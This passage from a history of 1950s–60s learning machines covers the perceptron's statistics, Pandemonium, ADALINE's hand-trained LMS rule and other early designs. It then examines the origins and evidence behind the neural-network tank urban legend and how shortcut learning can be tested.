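They add up to 0.0848. With 512 units, about 43 should come on for any bar, and the percentage meter should read about 8.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across random wirings. An operator could check this prediction without knowing how the machine was wired.

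### From activity to correct answers

To predict the machine's answers, Rosenblatt also needed the probability that a given unit responds to both of two different images. He used the 20 horizontal and 20 vertical bars again and joined the opposite edges of the field, so that a bar running off one side came back on the other. In the simplest experiment, forced learning used each bar once, with a step of +1 for each horizontal bar and −1 for each vertical one.

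A unit's final weight is then the number of horizontal bars that switch it on minus the number of vertical bars that do. The unit with the four listed connections would have a final weight of 2 − 3 = −1.

By Rosenblatt's formulas, a unit that responds to one horizontal bar has a 57 per cent chance of also responding to the bar one row higher, because the two bars share three quarters of their points. With these connections, the chance falls to 29 per cent for a shift of two rows, 11 per cent for three, and zero beyond that. The chance is 8.5 per cent for each of the 20 vertical bars. On average, such a unit responds to 2.9 horizontal bars, including the one being tested, and 1.7 vertical ones, which gives it a weight of about 1.25. The weights of the 43 or so active units in a machine of 512 should therefore add up to about +54, so the machine should call the bar horizontal.

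This explains the machine's success without attributing a specific function to any unit. The machine tends to classify an image correctly when the image shares more units with its own class than with the other, after adjusting for how often each image appears in training. R. D. Joseph, who did much of the analysis, proved that when this condition holds for a set of images, a large enough perceptron will almost certainly classify all of them correctly.

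The same reasoning shows when a task will be hard. In a second experiment, Rosenblatt kept the bars but numbered them by position and put the even numbers in one class and the odd numbers in the other. Every bar's two closest neighbours are then in the wrong class, and the average total falls to about a sixth of its former value. Rosenblatt published the ratio of the squared average to the variance for 100 units, which grows in proportion to the number of units. If the totals follow a normal distribution, as he assumed, his ratios give these chances that a randomly wired machine will classify a given bar correctly:

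| Association units | Horizontal or vertical | Even or odd |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 64% |
| 100 | 96% | 76% |
| 512 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The result is much weaker if a normal distribution is not assumed. For 100 units and the easier task, the general inequality Rosenblatt also used guarantees only that the chance is at least 66 per cent.

### What the averages leave out

A critic named Sutherland thought that random wiring ruled out this kind of explanation. He was writing about the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of the brain, in which people learn to recognise the same shape with different circuits, depending partly on chance differences in their nerve connections. Sutherland argued that if this were true, nobody could ever predict behaviour in detail from a detailed model of the underlying system. Rosenblatt replied that Sutherland had overlooked how orderly behaviour can arise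 from random parts, as it does in statistical mechanics, where physicists predict how a gas will behave without following each molecule.

Rosenblatt was right about the easier task. Almost every machine with 512 units gets a given bar right, so the differences between their circuits hardly matter. On the even and odd bars, the same machines would get about two of the 40 wrong on average. Which bars a machine gets wrong depends on its wiring, so the theory can give the expected number of mistakes but can't identify them.

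Rosenblatt wrote that for a given perceptron, training sequence and test image, the total reaching the response unit is a definite number, and that it is a random variable only across the class. The voltmeter's first setting measured that number, divided by n, on the one machine in the laboratory. If the Mark I misclassified a bar, the operator could read the total, list the active units from their lamps and trace each one back to its sensors on the printed pages. This would correctly account for the mistake. The wiring program's random numbers had determined which forty or so weights were involved, and those weights happened to add up to slightly the wrong side of zero.

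## Pandemonium, ADALINE and other learning machines of the 1960s

Other designers did not share Rosenblatt's preference for random wiring. Oliver Selfridge, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, built a program from parts that each measured one thing. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and M. E. Hoff attached the weights directly to the points of the image, with no random layer between them. Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler wrote a program that made its own small templates, which the two men could print. These designs made it easier to say what a part of the machine responded to, although the designers usually chose them for other reasons.

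### Pandemonium

*Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) proposed a model for recognition problems that nobody could specify adequately in advance. Selfridge had presented it the year before at a conference in Teddington, England. In *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, he confirmed that he took the name from Milton's *Paradise Lost* and explained it as Greek for "all the demons".

A demon in Pandemonium is a part of the program that does one job and reports the result as a number. Selfridge described large numbers as loud shouts. The lowest layer of demons holds the input. Each demon in the next layer measures one feature, such as the number of horizontal strokes in a letter. The cognitive demons are in the layer above, one for each possible answer, and each computes a weighted sum of the features with its own weights. A single decision demon at the top picks the letter with the largest sum.

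The program was to learn by adjusting the weights and occasionally replacing features. It scored a feature's worth by adding up the weights that all the cognitive demons gave it, ignoring their signs. If the demons for A, E and H give a feature weights of 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1, its worth is 1.8. A feature with weights of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 has a worth of only 0.2, so it would be a candidate for removal. The program replaced removed features by altering a feature that had done well or by combining two of them, for example with a logical AND.

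This score is easy to read but can mislead. A feature with a weight of 0.6 for each of the three letters also has a worth of 1.8, yet it adds the same amount to every letter's total, so it can never change the answer.

Selfridge's first test problem for Pandemonium was to tell dots from dashes in Morse code sent by hand. In standard Morse a dash lasts three times as long as a dot, but human operators follow this only loosely, so a fixed rule about length leads to mistakes. Selfridge claimed only that "on paper" the model seemed to lack the inflexibility of many earlier proposals, and he did not suggest that it could learn to type merely from hearing speech.

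He favoured separate demons partly because nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all affect one another. This independence also makes the program easier to understand. In a simplified version that accompanies the psychology textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e* (Oxford University Press), students can click on a cognitive demon to see which feature demons feed it. This kind of inspection works well as long as a person has chosen the features. Once the program starts to alter and combine them, somebody has to work out what each new feature measures.

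### Training ADALINE by hand

In *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, Widrow and Hoff (1960) described a machine about the size of a lunch pail that a person trained by turning knobs. They called it Adaline, for "adaptive linear", and most later writers put the name in capitals. The operator entered an image on a 4 by 4 square of toggle switches, each supplying +1 or −1. Sixteen potentiometers set the weights of these inputs. A seventeenth, the level control, had a constant input of +1 and took the place of an adjustable threshold. A meter showed the weighted sum, and the operator decided which class the needle's position stood for.

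To train the machine, the operator set another switch to the right answer and read the error (the right answer minus the sum) on the meter. The operator then turned all 17 knobs by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error, so that each knob removed one seventeenth of the original error. The knobs could be turned in any order, and the error was zero after the last one. The operator then repeated this for the next image. Widrow and Hoff wrote that the routine "requires no thought on the part of the operator".

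Let x₀ be the constant input, x₁ to xₙ the switches, w₀ to wₙ their weights and d the right answer. The procedure is then

error e = d − (w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

change in wᵢ = e × xᵢ/(n + 1)

A small ADALINE with three switches and a level control has four weights. Suppose they start at zero, the inputs are (1, 1, 1, −1) and the target is 1. The sum is 0 and the error is 1, so each weight moves by one quarter, the first three up and the last one down. The new sum is ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, and the error is 0.

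Training on another pattern usually brings back some of the error. The table continues the example with a second pattern, (1, 1, −1, −1), whose target is −1.

| Inputs | Target | Sum | Error | Weights after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.125, −0.125, 0.625, 0.125 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06, 0.06, 0.81, −0.06 |
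| 1, 1, −1, −1 | −1 | −0.625 | −0.375 | −0.03, −0.03, 0.91, 0.03 |

From the second row on, the error halves at every step, and the weights approach 0, 0, 1 and 0. The two patterns differ only in the third input, so the final weights show which input determines the answer. After the first change, the weights did not show this because all four were the same size.

The third row also shows how ADALINE's rule differs from the perceptron's. The sum of 0.25 already has the right sign, so the perceptron's error-correction rule would leave the weights unchanged, but ADALINE's rule changes them because the sum is not yet 1.

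Engineers now call the rule least mean squares, or LMS, because it reduces the average squared error. The slope of e² with respect to the weight wᵢ is −2exᵢ. Every xᵢ is 1 or −1, so all the slopes have the same size, and e² falls fastest when all the weights change by the same amount. In *The Hebbian-LMS Algorithm*, Widrow, Kim and Park write the general rule as adding 2μexᵢ to each weight, where μ controls the speed of learning. Setting μ to 1/(2(n + 1)) gives the hand procedure. In their slides, they call the 1960 machine the "knobby adaline".

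Widrow and Hoff pointed out that the average squared error is an exactly parabolic function of the weights, shaped like a bowl, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Their real aim was to minimise the number of wrong answers, and they argued that minimising the squared error does this if the errors are normally distributed around zero. They conceded in a footnote that settings which do not meet this condition might do better.

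### What the knobs and meter showed

Each ADALINE weight belonged to one point of the image, whereas a weight in the Mark I belonged to a unit wired to several random points. An ADALINE operator could therefore copy the 16 settings into a 4 by 4 square and see which points counted for each answer. The operator could also have used the meter to find the weights, since moving one switch from −1 to +1 raises the sum by twice that switch's weight. Testing all 16 switches this way would give the weight of every image point.

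The settings could still be misread. In the worked example, the first two inputs are always equal. Had training started from weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0, it would have ended at 0.5, −0.5, 1 and 0, because the first two weights cancel for both patterns and no error pushes them towards zero. The machine would give the same answers to those patterns, but three of its four knobs would seem to matter. It would also behave differently on a new pattern in which the first two inputs differed.

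Widrow and Hoff used the meter to measure how quickly and how well the machine learned. In one experiment they trained it on six patterns without noise. Every T should bring the needle to +60, every G to 0 and every F to −60. After each adjustment they read the errors on all six patterns and plotted the sum of their squares. They predicted from their theory that the errors would shrink with a time constant of about 17 patterns, one for each knob.

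A second experiment tested how much a machine could learn from a few examples. Widrow and Hoff made 100 versions of the letters X, T, C and J on a 3 by 3 grid by introducing errors at random in a tenth of the positions. Even the best settings for all 100 patterns misclassified 12 of them. They then reset the weights to zero, trained the machine on ten patterns picked at random, and tested it on all 100. In four such trials it made 25, 19, 20 and 28 mistakes.

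On average, the number of mistakes exceeded the minimum possible by 91.5 per cent. The theory predicted an excess of (n + 1)/N, where n is the number of inputs and N is the number of training patterns. Here that is 10/10, or 100 per cent. Widrow and Hoff drew from this formula the rule of thumb that a classifier needs several times as many training patterns as inputs. They only suspected that the rule would hold generally, and four trials on one set of letters can't establish it for other machines.

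Widrow and Hoff published the patterns, the error counts and the learning curve from these tests, but not the knob settings, so readers can't tell which points of the grid separated a T from a J. In 1960 weights were treated as settings to adjust until the error was small. Widrow and Hoff came closer to giving them a meaning when they proposed a vote taker, which would combine the outputs of several unreliable computers working on the same problem. With every weight at +1 and the level at zero, an ADALINE outputs the majority vote. Training would give the more reliable computers larger weights, and since each input comes from a known computer, its weight would be a rough measure of how far to trust that computer.

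Some engineers argued over whether ADALINE's inputs of +1 and −1 were better than the perceptron's 1 and 0. In Rosenblatt's 1963 collection, Kesler and Nagy proved that the choice makes no difference to what a single unit can compute, provided that its threshold is adjustable. An input s of +1 or −1 becomes 1 or 0 when rewritten as (1 + s)/2. With the same weights, the new weighted sum is half the old one plus half the total of the weights. Changing the threshold from θ to θ/2 plus half the total of the weights therefore keeps every output the same. The two machines can have identical weights and differ only in their thresholds, so the weights alone are not enough to tell which kind of input a machine was meant for.

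### Removing the knobs

Nobody could train a large network by turning knobs, so Widrow and Hoff wanted a sealed electronic ADALINE with an input, an output, a power supply and a line for the right answer. Their June 1960 report describes a first array, for 5 by 5 images, that stored each weight in a magnetic core with several holes. A pulse of current changed the stored value by a small step, and the value survived a power failure. The same read-out wires ran through all the cores, so they delivered the sum the machine needed rather than the separate weights.

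By October Widrow had another device, the memistor, a resistor that works by electroplating. He described it in *An Adaptive "Adaline" Neuron Using Chemical "Memistors"*, a technical report listed in Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow*. A control current deposits copper on a graphite rod or strips it off, and the amount of copper sets the resistance. An operator can see the position of a knob but has to measure a memistor's resistance electrically.

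Electronic weights made it practical to combine units. A single ADALINE can sort its inputs into two classes in only some of the possible ways. Widrow's group overcame this limit with MADALINE, for "many ADALINEs", in which several trainable units fed a fixed element such as a majority vote. If the vote was wrong, the training rule reversed it by changing the units that needed the least adjustment. Suppose three units have sums of 0.9, −0.1 and −1.4 and the answer should be +1. The vote is two to one for −1, so the rule changes the unit at −0.1, which is nearer to changing sign, and leaves the one at −1.4 alone.

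The majority vote was easy to understand because people had designed it. The role of each trainable unit was harder to understand, because it depended on which unit's weighted sum happened to be closest to zero when a mistake occurred. One unit's weights might make sense only alongside the weights of the others, since training had adjusted it to help outvote their mistakes.

### A program that made its own features

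Selfridge's idea of replacing weak features reappeared in a program for the IBM 709 computer, described in *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates and Adjusts its Own Operators* (Uhr and Vossler, 1961). One version started with no features. The "operators" were feature detectors. The simplest kind was a 5 by 5 template in which a 1 required a filled point, a 0 required an empty one, and a blank accepted either.

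The program made a template by copying a 5 by 5 patch from a random position in the current image. It blanked every 0 that touched a 1, and then some of the remaining cells at random, so that the template would tolerate small distortions. The program then slid the template across the whole character, which was drawn on a 20 by 20 grid, and recorded the number of matches, their average horizontal and vertical positions, and their average squared distance from the centre. It converted each of the four measurements to a number from 0 to 7. Other operators combined two existing measurements by one of 16 logical or arithmetical rules, and the program could combine the results again.

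Adjustable weights from 0 to 7, which Uhr and Vossler called amplifiers, controlled how much each measurement counted for each letter. After every answer, the program compared the right letter with any others that had scored about as well or better. It raised the weight of a measurement that would have picked the right letter by itself and lowered the weight of one that would have picked the wrong letter. A measurement that did not distinguish the two letters lost a point one time in eight.

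The program calculated a success count for each operator from the average weights, with extra credit if other operators used it. A new operator started with a count of 3, and if the count fell below that, the program discarded the operator and generated another. Letters the program got wrong caused the largest changes in the weights, so new templates tended to come from the images it had failed to recognise.

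Uhr and Vossler tested several versions of their program on seven sets of hand-printed letters from A to E. With 48 templates that people had designed to find lines, curves and the ends of strokes, the program correctly identified 70 to 80 per cent of the letters in the last few sets. When it generated all its own operators, up to 40 templates and 160 combinations, it scored 86 per cent on the second to seventh sets. On a second pass through all seven sets, it missed two of the 35 letters, a score of 94 per cent.

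They examined what the program had made, and printed six templates from the run that reached 94 per cent beside some of their own designs. They concluded that the program had made "a different, and, apparently, more powerful, choice of operators" than evidence about human vision had suggested to them. The scores only weakly support this. The runs with designed templates used changing rules for adjusting the weights, the designed set had no combinations chosen by the same process of trial and elimination, and a difference of a few percentage points on 30 letters is only two or three letters.

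The six templates are pictures, so a reader can see exactly what each one matches. Uhr and Vossler did not say which letters any of them helped to tell apart, or why it had survived. To answer that, they would also have had to study the weights. Forty templates with four measurements each, plus 160 combinations, make 320 measurements, and with five letters there are 1,600 weights. In another run, the program used the 400 separate points of the image and 500 combinations of them, and Uhr and Vossler compared the weights of the two groups. The combinations generally had somewhat higher weights, which suggested that they were more useful, though the program recognised only a little over 30 per cent of the letters.

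Uhr and Vossler hoped to learn from such results. They described the program as "something of an experimenter on its own" and expected the operators it ended up with to provide information about competing methods of pattern recognition. This approach uses the inside of a trained program to learn about the problem it has solved, as well as to check the program.

Uhr and Vossler later republished the paper in a book, with results from a revised program that ran about 40 times faster. They had cut every weight to a single bit, so that a measurement either counted for a letter or did not. Each template now recorded only whether it had matched somewhere in each of nine parts of the image. They made these changes for speed, but the program also became simpler to read. By the sixth pass through the alphabet, it recognised all 26 letters in the sets it had trained on and 96 per cent of those in new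 sets by other people. It recognised 95 per cent of known drawings of cartoon faces and simple objects, and 70 per cent of new ones.

### MINOS and Tobermory

Stanford Research Institute, which was separate from Widrow's laboratory, built a series of learning machines called MINOS for the military. The 1989 magazine column *Programming Paradigms* quotes the official aim as finding methods for "graphical data processing for military requirements". The columnist took this to mean finding tanks in aerial photographs, a task that engineers at Philco also took up in the early 1960s. The institute's team made its artificial neurons from magnetic cores with several holes, a type of part that Widrow and Hoff had planned to use. A core's magnetic state is invisible, so examining a weight meant measuring it electrically.

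The institute's published comparisons dealt with training. SRI's *Artificial intelligence publications* lists a report on three training rules that measured how efficiently machines learned from inputs of 1 and 0 and from inputs of +1 and −1. Kesler and Nagy cited the report in their own note comparing the two kinds of input, which appeared in Rosenblatt's collection. They had simulated a unit with five inputs and given it 65,536 ways of sorting sets of ten patterns into two classes, of which it could learn 3,186. Training with +1 and −1 took 58 per cent as many rounds as training with 1 and 0 when four of the five inputs were on, but 20 per cent more when only one was on. The institute's team had seen a similar shift but still judged +1 and −1 better in general. These experiments help an engineer choose a design, but neither comparison shows what the trained units had come to respond to.

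Rosenblatt's group at Cornell built a much larger successor to the Mark I, this one for sound. Nagy (1963), in *System and Circuit Designs for the Tobermory Perceptron*, explains that the group named it after the talking, eavesdropping cat in a Saki story. They planned to use it for experiments on words, music, accents and the voices of individual speakers.

The sound first went through 45 filters, each passing a different frequency band. Forty circuits each compared the strength of a chosen pair of filter signals, with one output for "the first is stronger" and another for "the second is stronger". These 80 outputs then passed down chains of 20 delay circuits, so the machine could use recent sound as well as current sound. This gave a pattern of 80 × 20 = 1,600 points, each on or off, covering up to two seconds of speech. The comparisons used ratios, so speaking more loudly or moving closer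 to the microphone made little difference.

People had designed this part, and every point in the pattern had a definite meaning, for example that one band had been stronger than another by more than a set ratio half a second earlier. The signals then went through a plugboard to 1,000 association units, and the experimenters could connect each unit to any points in the pattern. Each association unit had a separate weight for each of 12 response units, which made 12,000 weights in all. The 12 responses could form 2¹² = 4,096 different code words.

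Operators in the control room could display the sound, the filter outputs and the loudness on an oscilloscope. Pilot lamps at the ends of the delay lines showed when a comparison had exceeded its threshold. Nagy's design also included an activity indicator for the association units and testers for the wiring. The instruments therefore covered the input best, and the operators already knew what each signal there stood for.

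The weights were magnetic states in 12,000 small cores of wound tape, more than 23 times as many as the Mark I's potentiometers. Even with a meter that could pick out a single core, an operator who took ten seconds per reading would have needed more than 33 hours to list them all. The group instead had an electric typewriter print each response unit's reinforcement history, which showed when training had adjusted its weights. To work out the weights from that record, someone would also have had to know which of the 1,000 association units were on at each adjustment.

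## The tank photographs and the question of what a network had learned

Teachers of machine learning often tell a story in which the US Army trained a neural network to pick out photographs of woods with tanks hidden in them. In the story, the network got every test picture right but made mistakes on a new set, because it had learned to recognise the weather. The photographers had taken all the pictures with tanks in one kind of weather and all those without tanks in another.

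The network in the story had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the trainers meant the network to learn. Real networks learn shortcuts, but this case is doubtful. Engineers built networks to find tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. One man remembered suggesting at a talk that such a network had learned only brightness, but nobody has produced a record showing that he was right.

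### Tanks in aerial photographs at Philco

Philco, an electronics company with a laboratory in Blue Bell, Pennsylvania, studied how a machine might screen aerial photographs for the Army. The machine would pick out the parts of the film worth a closer look, and a human interpreter would decide what was in them. Harley (1962) and four colleagues reported on the project to the Army Signal Corps. Harley, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall gave typical figures for the task in a 1968 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. One frame covered a 1,000-foot square of ground, or a million points at a resolution of one foot. An armoured vehicle and a narrow border around it took up 12 by 25 points, or 300 in all, and the vehicle could face in any direction.

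*Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes a classifier that worked in stages. The first layer consisted of threshold units, each of which took its inputs from a small patch of the image, and neighbouring patches overlapped. Further levels of weighted threshold units combined these local decisions to classify the whole image. Kanal and Randall estimated the weights statistically, from samples of the target and samples of other images, rather than by correcting one mistake after another as a perceptron would.

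Kanal recalled the project in 1991, in the foreword to a book on neural networks and statistics. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, quotes the passage in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the most thorough search for the origin of the story. Kanal wrote that the project had been unclassified, but the method worked well enough in practice that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. The agency then gave the money it had promised his group to a group working on optical filtering.

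Kanal mentioned no failure, but his account is only moderate evidence that the system worked, because he was describing his own project and an agency may classify a report on target detection for reasons other than success. Branwen finds that the 1964 paper resembles the story in some respects, including the number of images, but also contains no report of a failure or of a later field trial that could have exposed one.

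### Fredkin's question

In February 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI who had retold the story without being able to find its source, and claimed to be that source. Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier where someone gave a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. He recalled commenting at the end that the picture with the tanks had obviously been made on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely trained itself to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

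Fredkin did not say whether the speaker answered or whether anyone tested the objection afterwards. He did not name the speaker or give an exact year, and he was recalling a remark made from the floor fifty years earlier. If there were only two pictures, as he recalled, his objection was even stronger than he made it, because any difference between them would be enough to tell them apart.

### How the story reached print

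The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, and his brother Stuart published the story in 1992 in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. A BBC television series had broadcast a similar version the previous November. In the brothers' version, the army photographed a wood with and without tanks, and the trained network succeeded even on pictures the researchers had kept out of training. It then failed completely on new pictures of the same wood. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them.

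The brothers argued that the network might have generalised after all, but using a different definition of the two classes from the start, and that the new pictures only revealed the difference. They concluded that a network must resemble the human brain in its structure and experience to generalise as people do.

They introduced the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", connectionism being another name for the neural-network approach. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman pointed out that Hubert Dreyfus used almost the same passage that year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, but without the words "the legend of". Neither text cites a source. Dreyfus's book revised one from 1972 that does not contain the story.

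Branwen collected more than twenty versions. Those from 1992, 1994 and 1997 that specify the weather put the tanks in sunshine, as does Fredkin's recollection. In a 1998 web page, Neil Fraser put them under clouds and added that there were 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, with half of each group locked in a vault until the test. A 2003 computing textbook and Yudkowsky's 2008 version repeat both the clouds and the numbers. The agreement among these three is poor evidence for these details, since the later writers may have taken them from Fraser or from someone who had read him.

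Other versions of the story differ in more than the weather. In some, the network distinguishes American from Soviet tanks, or real tanks from plywood ones. In another, the clue is the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer took the empty scenes after lunch. Lecture notes from Rice University in 2002 set the story during the Gulf War and describe robot tanks opening fire on hazy days. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984, told about pigeons instead of a network.

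### Minsky and the Bach chorales

Marvin Minsky, who worked on neural networks in the 1950s and later became one of their best-known critics, told two such stories on film in January 2011. In Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, he describes a friend in Italy who had a large perceptron with visual inputs. The friend showed it pages of music and trained it to distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by students at the local conservatory.

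Minsky looked through the pages and noticed that one set had single whole notes in one of the lower corners, while the other, he thought, usually had four quarter notes there. A machine could therefore sort the pages by that corner alone, without analyzing the harmony. His friend checked the data and told him he had guessed right.

Minsky had seen the pages himself, so his account is better evidence than a story he had only heard. But he did not name the friend, and as he spoke he changed his mind about whether the corner was the left or the right one. By going through the pages, his friend could confirm that the corner separated Bach from the students, but not that the perceptron used it. To find that out, the friend would have had to cover the corner and run the machine again, or paste a student's corner onto a page of Bach.

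Minsky then told the tank story as fact, but gave a different cause. In his version, the perceptron perfectly distinguished forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from those without. A few hours later, its embarrassed trainers found that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker. The machine was measuring the total light. Minsky knew the field in the 1960s, so his account deserves more weight than a textbook's, but he placed the event only at "one of our research institutions" and did not explain how he had learned of it.

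### The case against the story

Branwen concludes that the failure never happened as people tell it. Writers who cite a source for the story cite a recent one, usually Dreyfus, and it can't be traced further back. Versions differ on nearly every detail, from the decade to the number of photographs. The story also has the usual marks of an urban legend, including a neat moral, a respected institution and a failure that everyone has heard about secondhand. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, nevertheless lists it as Incident 29. One of the reports attached to that entry, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011), consists of excerpts from Branwen's own collection.

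Branwen also proposes how the legend arose, in seven steps. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Proposed step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fredkin hears a talk on Kanal and Randall's work | none that places him there |
| He asks whether the network has learned brightness | his email of 2013 |
| Nobody at the talk can answer him | none |
| Listeners repeat the question until it becomes a finding | none directly |
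| Kanal and Randall publish nothing that would correct the rumour | Kanal's account of the classified reports and lost funding |
| Tellers invent the missing details | the contradictions between versions |
| One version reaches Dreyfus, who spreads it | the texts of 1992 and the later writers who rely on them |

The first step matters most because Branwen's strongest argument depends on it. Harley and colleagues had planned to correct their photographs for brightness before classifying them. They used an operation called the Laplacian, which in their words "eliminates absolute brightness scale". Fredkin's suspicion was therefore probably wrong if he was talking about the Philco network, but Philco's precautions have no bearing on it if he was talking about another network.

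Fredkin's description does not fit Philco's design very well. "Random net" was a natural name for a randomly wired machine like the Mark I, but the Philco engineers had calculated their weights and arranged the inputs in patches. Fredkin also remembered two pictures of a field, while Kanal and Randall worked from samples of many images.

Such a talk could also have come from somewhere other than Philco. O'Connor found that the CIA had its own secret perceptron programme from 1963. *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a declassified study for another sponsor, describes a learning program that adjusted its weights by a method like Widrow and Hoff's and sorted images of aircraft, bridges, road intersections, tanks and plain background. The contractor had planned to use the Conflex I, the perceptron's rival at the CIA, but its disc memory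 failed and the engineers had to simulate it on two ordinary computers. This work is probably too late to be the subject of Fredkin's talk, but it weakens Branwen's argument that Philco is the likely origin because tanks were such a rare subject for early networks.

Kaufman had independently reached a similar conclusion. He thought someone had probably made the story up to illustrate a common mistake, partly because nobody involved had come forward to correct it. Fredkin had written to Yudkowsky two years earlier, though he could confirm only the question. Kaufman had also assumed that any such project must date from the 1980s. In 2017, after a reader showed him Kanal and Randall's paper, he added a note saying he had been wrong about the date.

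The missing records therefore justify a weaker claim than Branwen's. Nobody has documented the failure, so no one should repeat it as fact. But some of the relevant reports were secret, and a small team that discovered such an embarrassing mistake within hours might never have written it down.

### Testing for brightness

Engineers in the 1960s could have tested Fredkin's suspicion without understanding the network. The simplest test is to measure the average brightness of each photograph, choose the brightness level that best separates the training pictures with tanks from those without, and count how many of the remaining pictures fall on the correct side of it. If this rule does no better than chance, average brightness alone cannot explain the network's success. If the rule does as well as the network, the network's scores are no evidence that it can recognise a tank.

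The size of the picture matters here. In one of Philco's full frames, a tank covers 300 points out of a million. On a scale of brightness from 0 to 255, a tank 100 levels darker than the ground lowers the average of the frame by

100 × 300/1,000,000 = 0.03 levels.

No tank could visibly change that average, so if the average separated the two classes, the cause would have to be the light, the film or the place. In a small patch of 600 points, the same tank would lower the average by 50 levels, and darkness would be a reasonable but crude sign of a tank. The Mark I's tests had a similar problem. Adding the ship to the patterned backgrounds in Murray's slides changed the number of lit points, so a machine that only counted lit points might have classified many of the slides correctly.

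A good score for the brightness rule shows that the shortcut was available. To find out whether the network used it, a researcher has to change the brightness and leave everything else alone, for example by lightening the dim pictures until both classes have the same average brightness. If the trained network's outputs change, it was relying on brightness. Training a new network on the corrected pictures instead tests whether they contain enough other information to separate the classes.

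For a single unit, the weights are enough. Adding the same amount c to every input changes the weighted sum by

c × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Uniform changes in brightness therefore have no effect on a unit whose weights add up to zero, but they strongly affect a unit whose weights are all positive. Anyone with a list of the weights could check this by adding them up.

The Laplacian works on the same principle. It replaces each point of the image with four times its brightness minus the brightness of the points above, below, left and right of it. The weights are 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1, and they add up to zero. Take a point with a brightness of 90 whose neighbours have values of 50, 50, 50 and 90:

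| Picture | Point | Neighbours | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 90 | 50, 50, 50, 90 | 360 − 240 = 120 |
| 40 added to every point | 130 | 90, 90, 90, 130 | 520 − 400 = 120 |
| every point multiplied by 1.5 | 135 | 75, 75, 75, 135 | 540 − 360 = 180 |

The added 40 cancels out because it is added four times and subtracted four times. The result is zero on evenly lit ground, so mostly edges and fine detail remain. Multiplying every value does change the result, and stronger sunlight is closer to multiplication than to addition. That change makes no difference if the next step records only whether each result is positive or negative, but it can matter with a cut-off other than zero.

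Shadows are harder to remove. On a sunny day, a point with a brightness of 100 may lie next to a shadow with a brightness of 40. Its Laplacian is then 400 − 340 = 60, but without the shadow it would be 0. A network given only the processed pictures could still recognise sunny days by the number of edges. Philco's preprocessing therefore protected much better against the difference in overall brightness in Fredkin's version than against the shadows in the Dreyfus version. Branwen adds that the Philco photographs seem to have been taken from too low an altitude for clouds to appear in them, but clouds above an aircraft also remove shadows from the ground.

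Other researchers besides Philco's engineers treated brightness as a nuisance. In *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, Duda and Munson (1967) studied a photographic process that removed the grey tones from a landscape and left solid outlines around its main features. They thought it might be useful for simplifying aerial photographs before a recognition machine received them. The engineers of the legend, who never thought about the light, were not typical of specialists in the field.

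### Why held-back photographs are not enough

In Fraser's version, the researchers trained the network on half the photographs and tested it on the other half, and it got all 100 right. A careful statistician would recommend such a test because it is good at exposing a network that has only memorised its training pictures, which would not help it with new ones. In some other versions, the network fails this test, which would suggest memorisation rather than a shortcut.

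The test cannot detect a shortcut that works across the whole collection. If every photograph with a tank is dark and every other photograph is bright, both halves will show the same pattern however the researchers divide them. A perfect score on 100 held-back pictures is strong evidence that the error rate is below about 3 per cent, but only for further pictures taken on the same two days with the same film and camera. For the effect of weather, the researchers have a sample of two days, one for each class, and taking a thousand more photographs on those days would not make it larger.

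Changing the source of the pictures is a better test. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tried this in 2011 with several standard collections of photographs, using a simpler kind of classifier than a neural network. A program that had learned to recognise cars from one collection scored 57 per cent on that collection and 36 per cent on another. The results show how much a score can depend on the source of the pictures, but Branwen, who thinks the tank story exaggerates the problem, finds some reassurance in them because performance never fell to nearly zero.

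Branwen's list of real shortcuts includes a network that identified fish partly by the boat the photograph came from, and X-rays whose written annotations revealed the hospital. Researchers have also found an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, and a pneumonia program that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, described a mistake in his own laboratory very close to the legend. His group trained a classifier on photographs of 54 kinds of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens one box, and therefore one kind, at a time. The insects were in alcohol, which formed bubbles that differed from day to day.

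The classifier did surprisingly well. Dietterich's group used a saliency map, a picture that marks which parts of an input most affected the answer, and found that the classifier was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. In the Dreyfus version of the tank story, and in most of the others, somebody finds the explanation by looking at the photographs, without examining the network. Looking is enough to catch a difference as obvious as sunshine, but nobody in Dietterich's laboratory had thought of bubbles. He concluded that experimenters should "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". For the tanks, that would have meant driving them in and out of the wood in random order over many days, and photographing the wood each time.

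## Minsky and Papert's proofs of what a perceptron can compute

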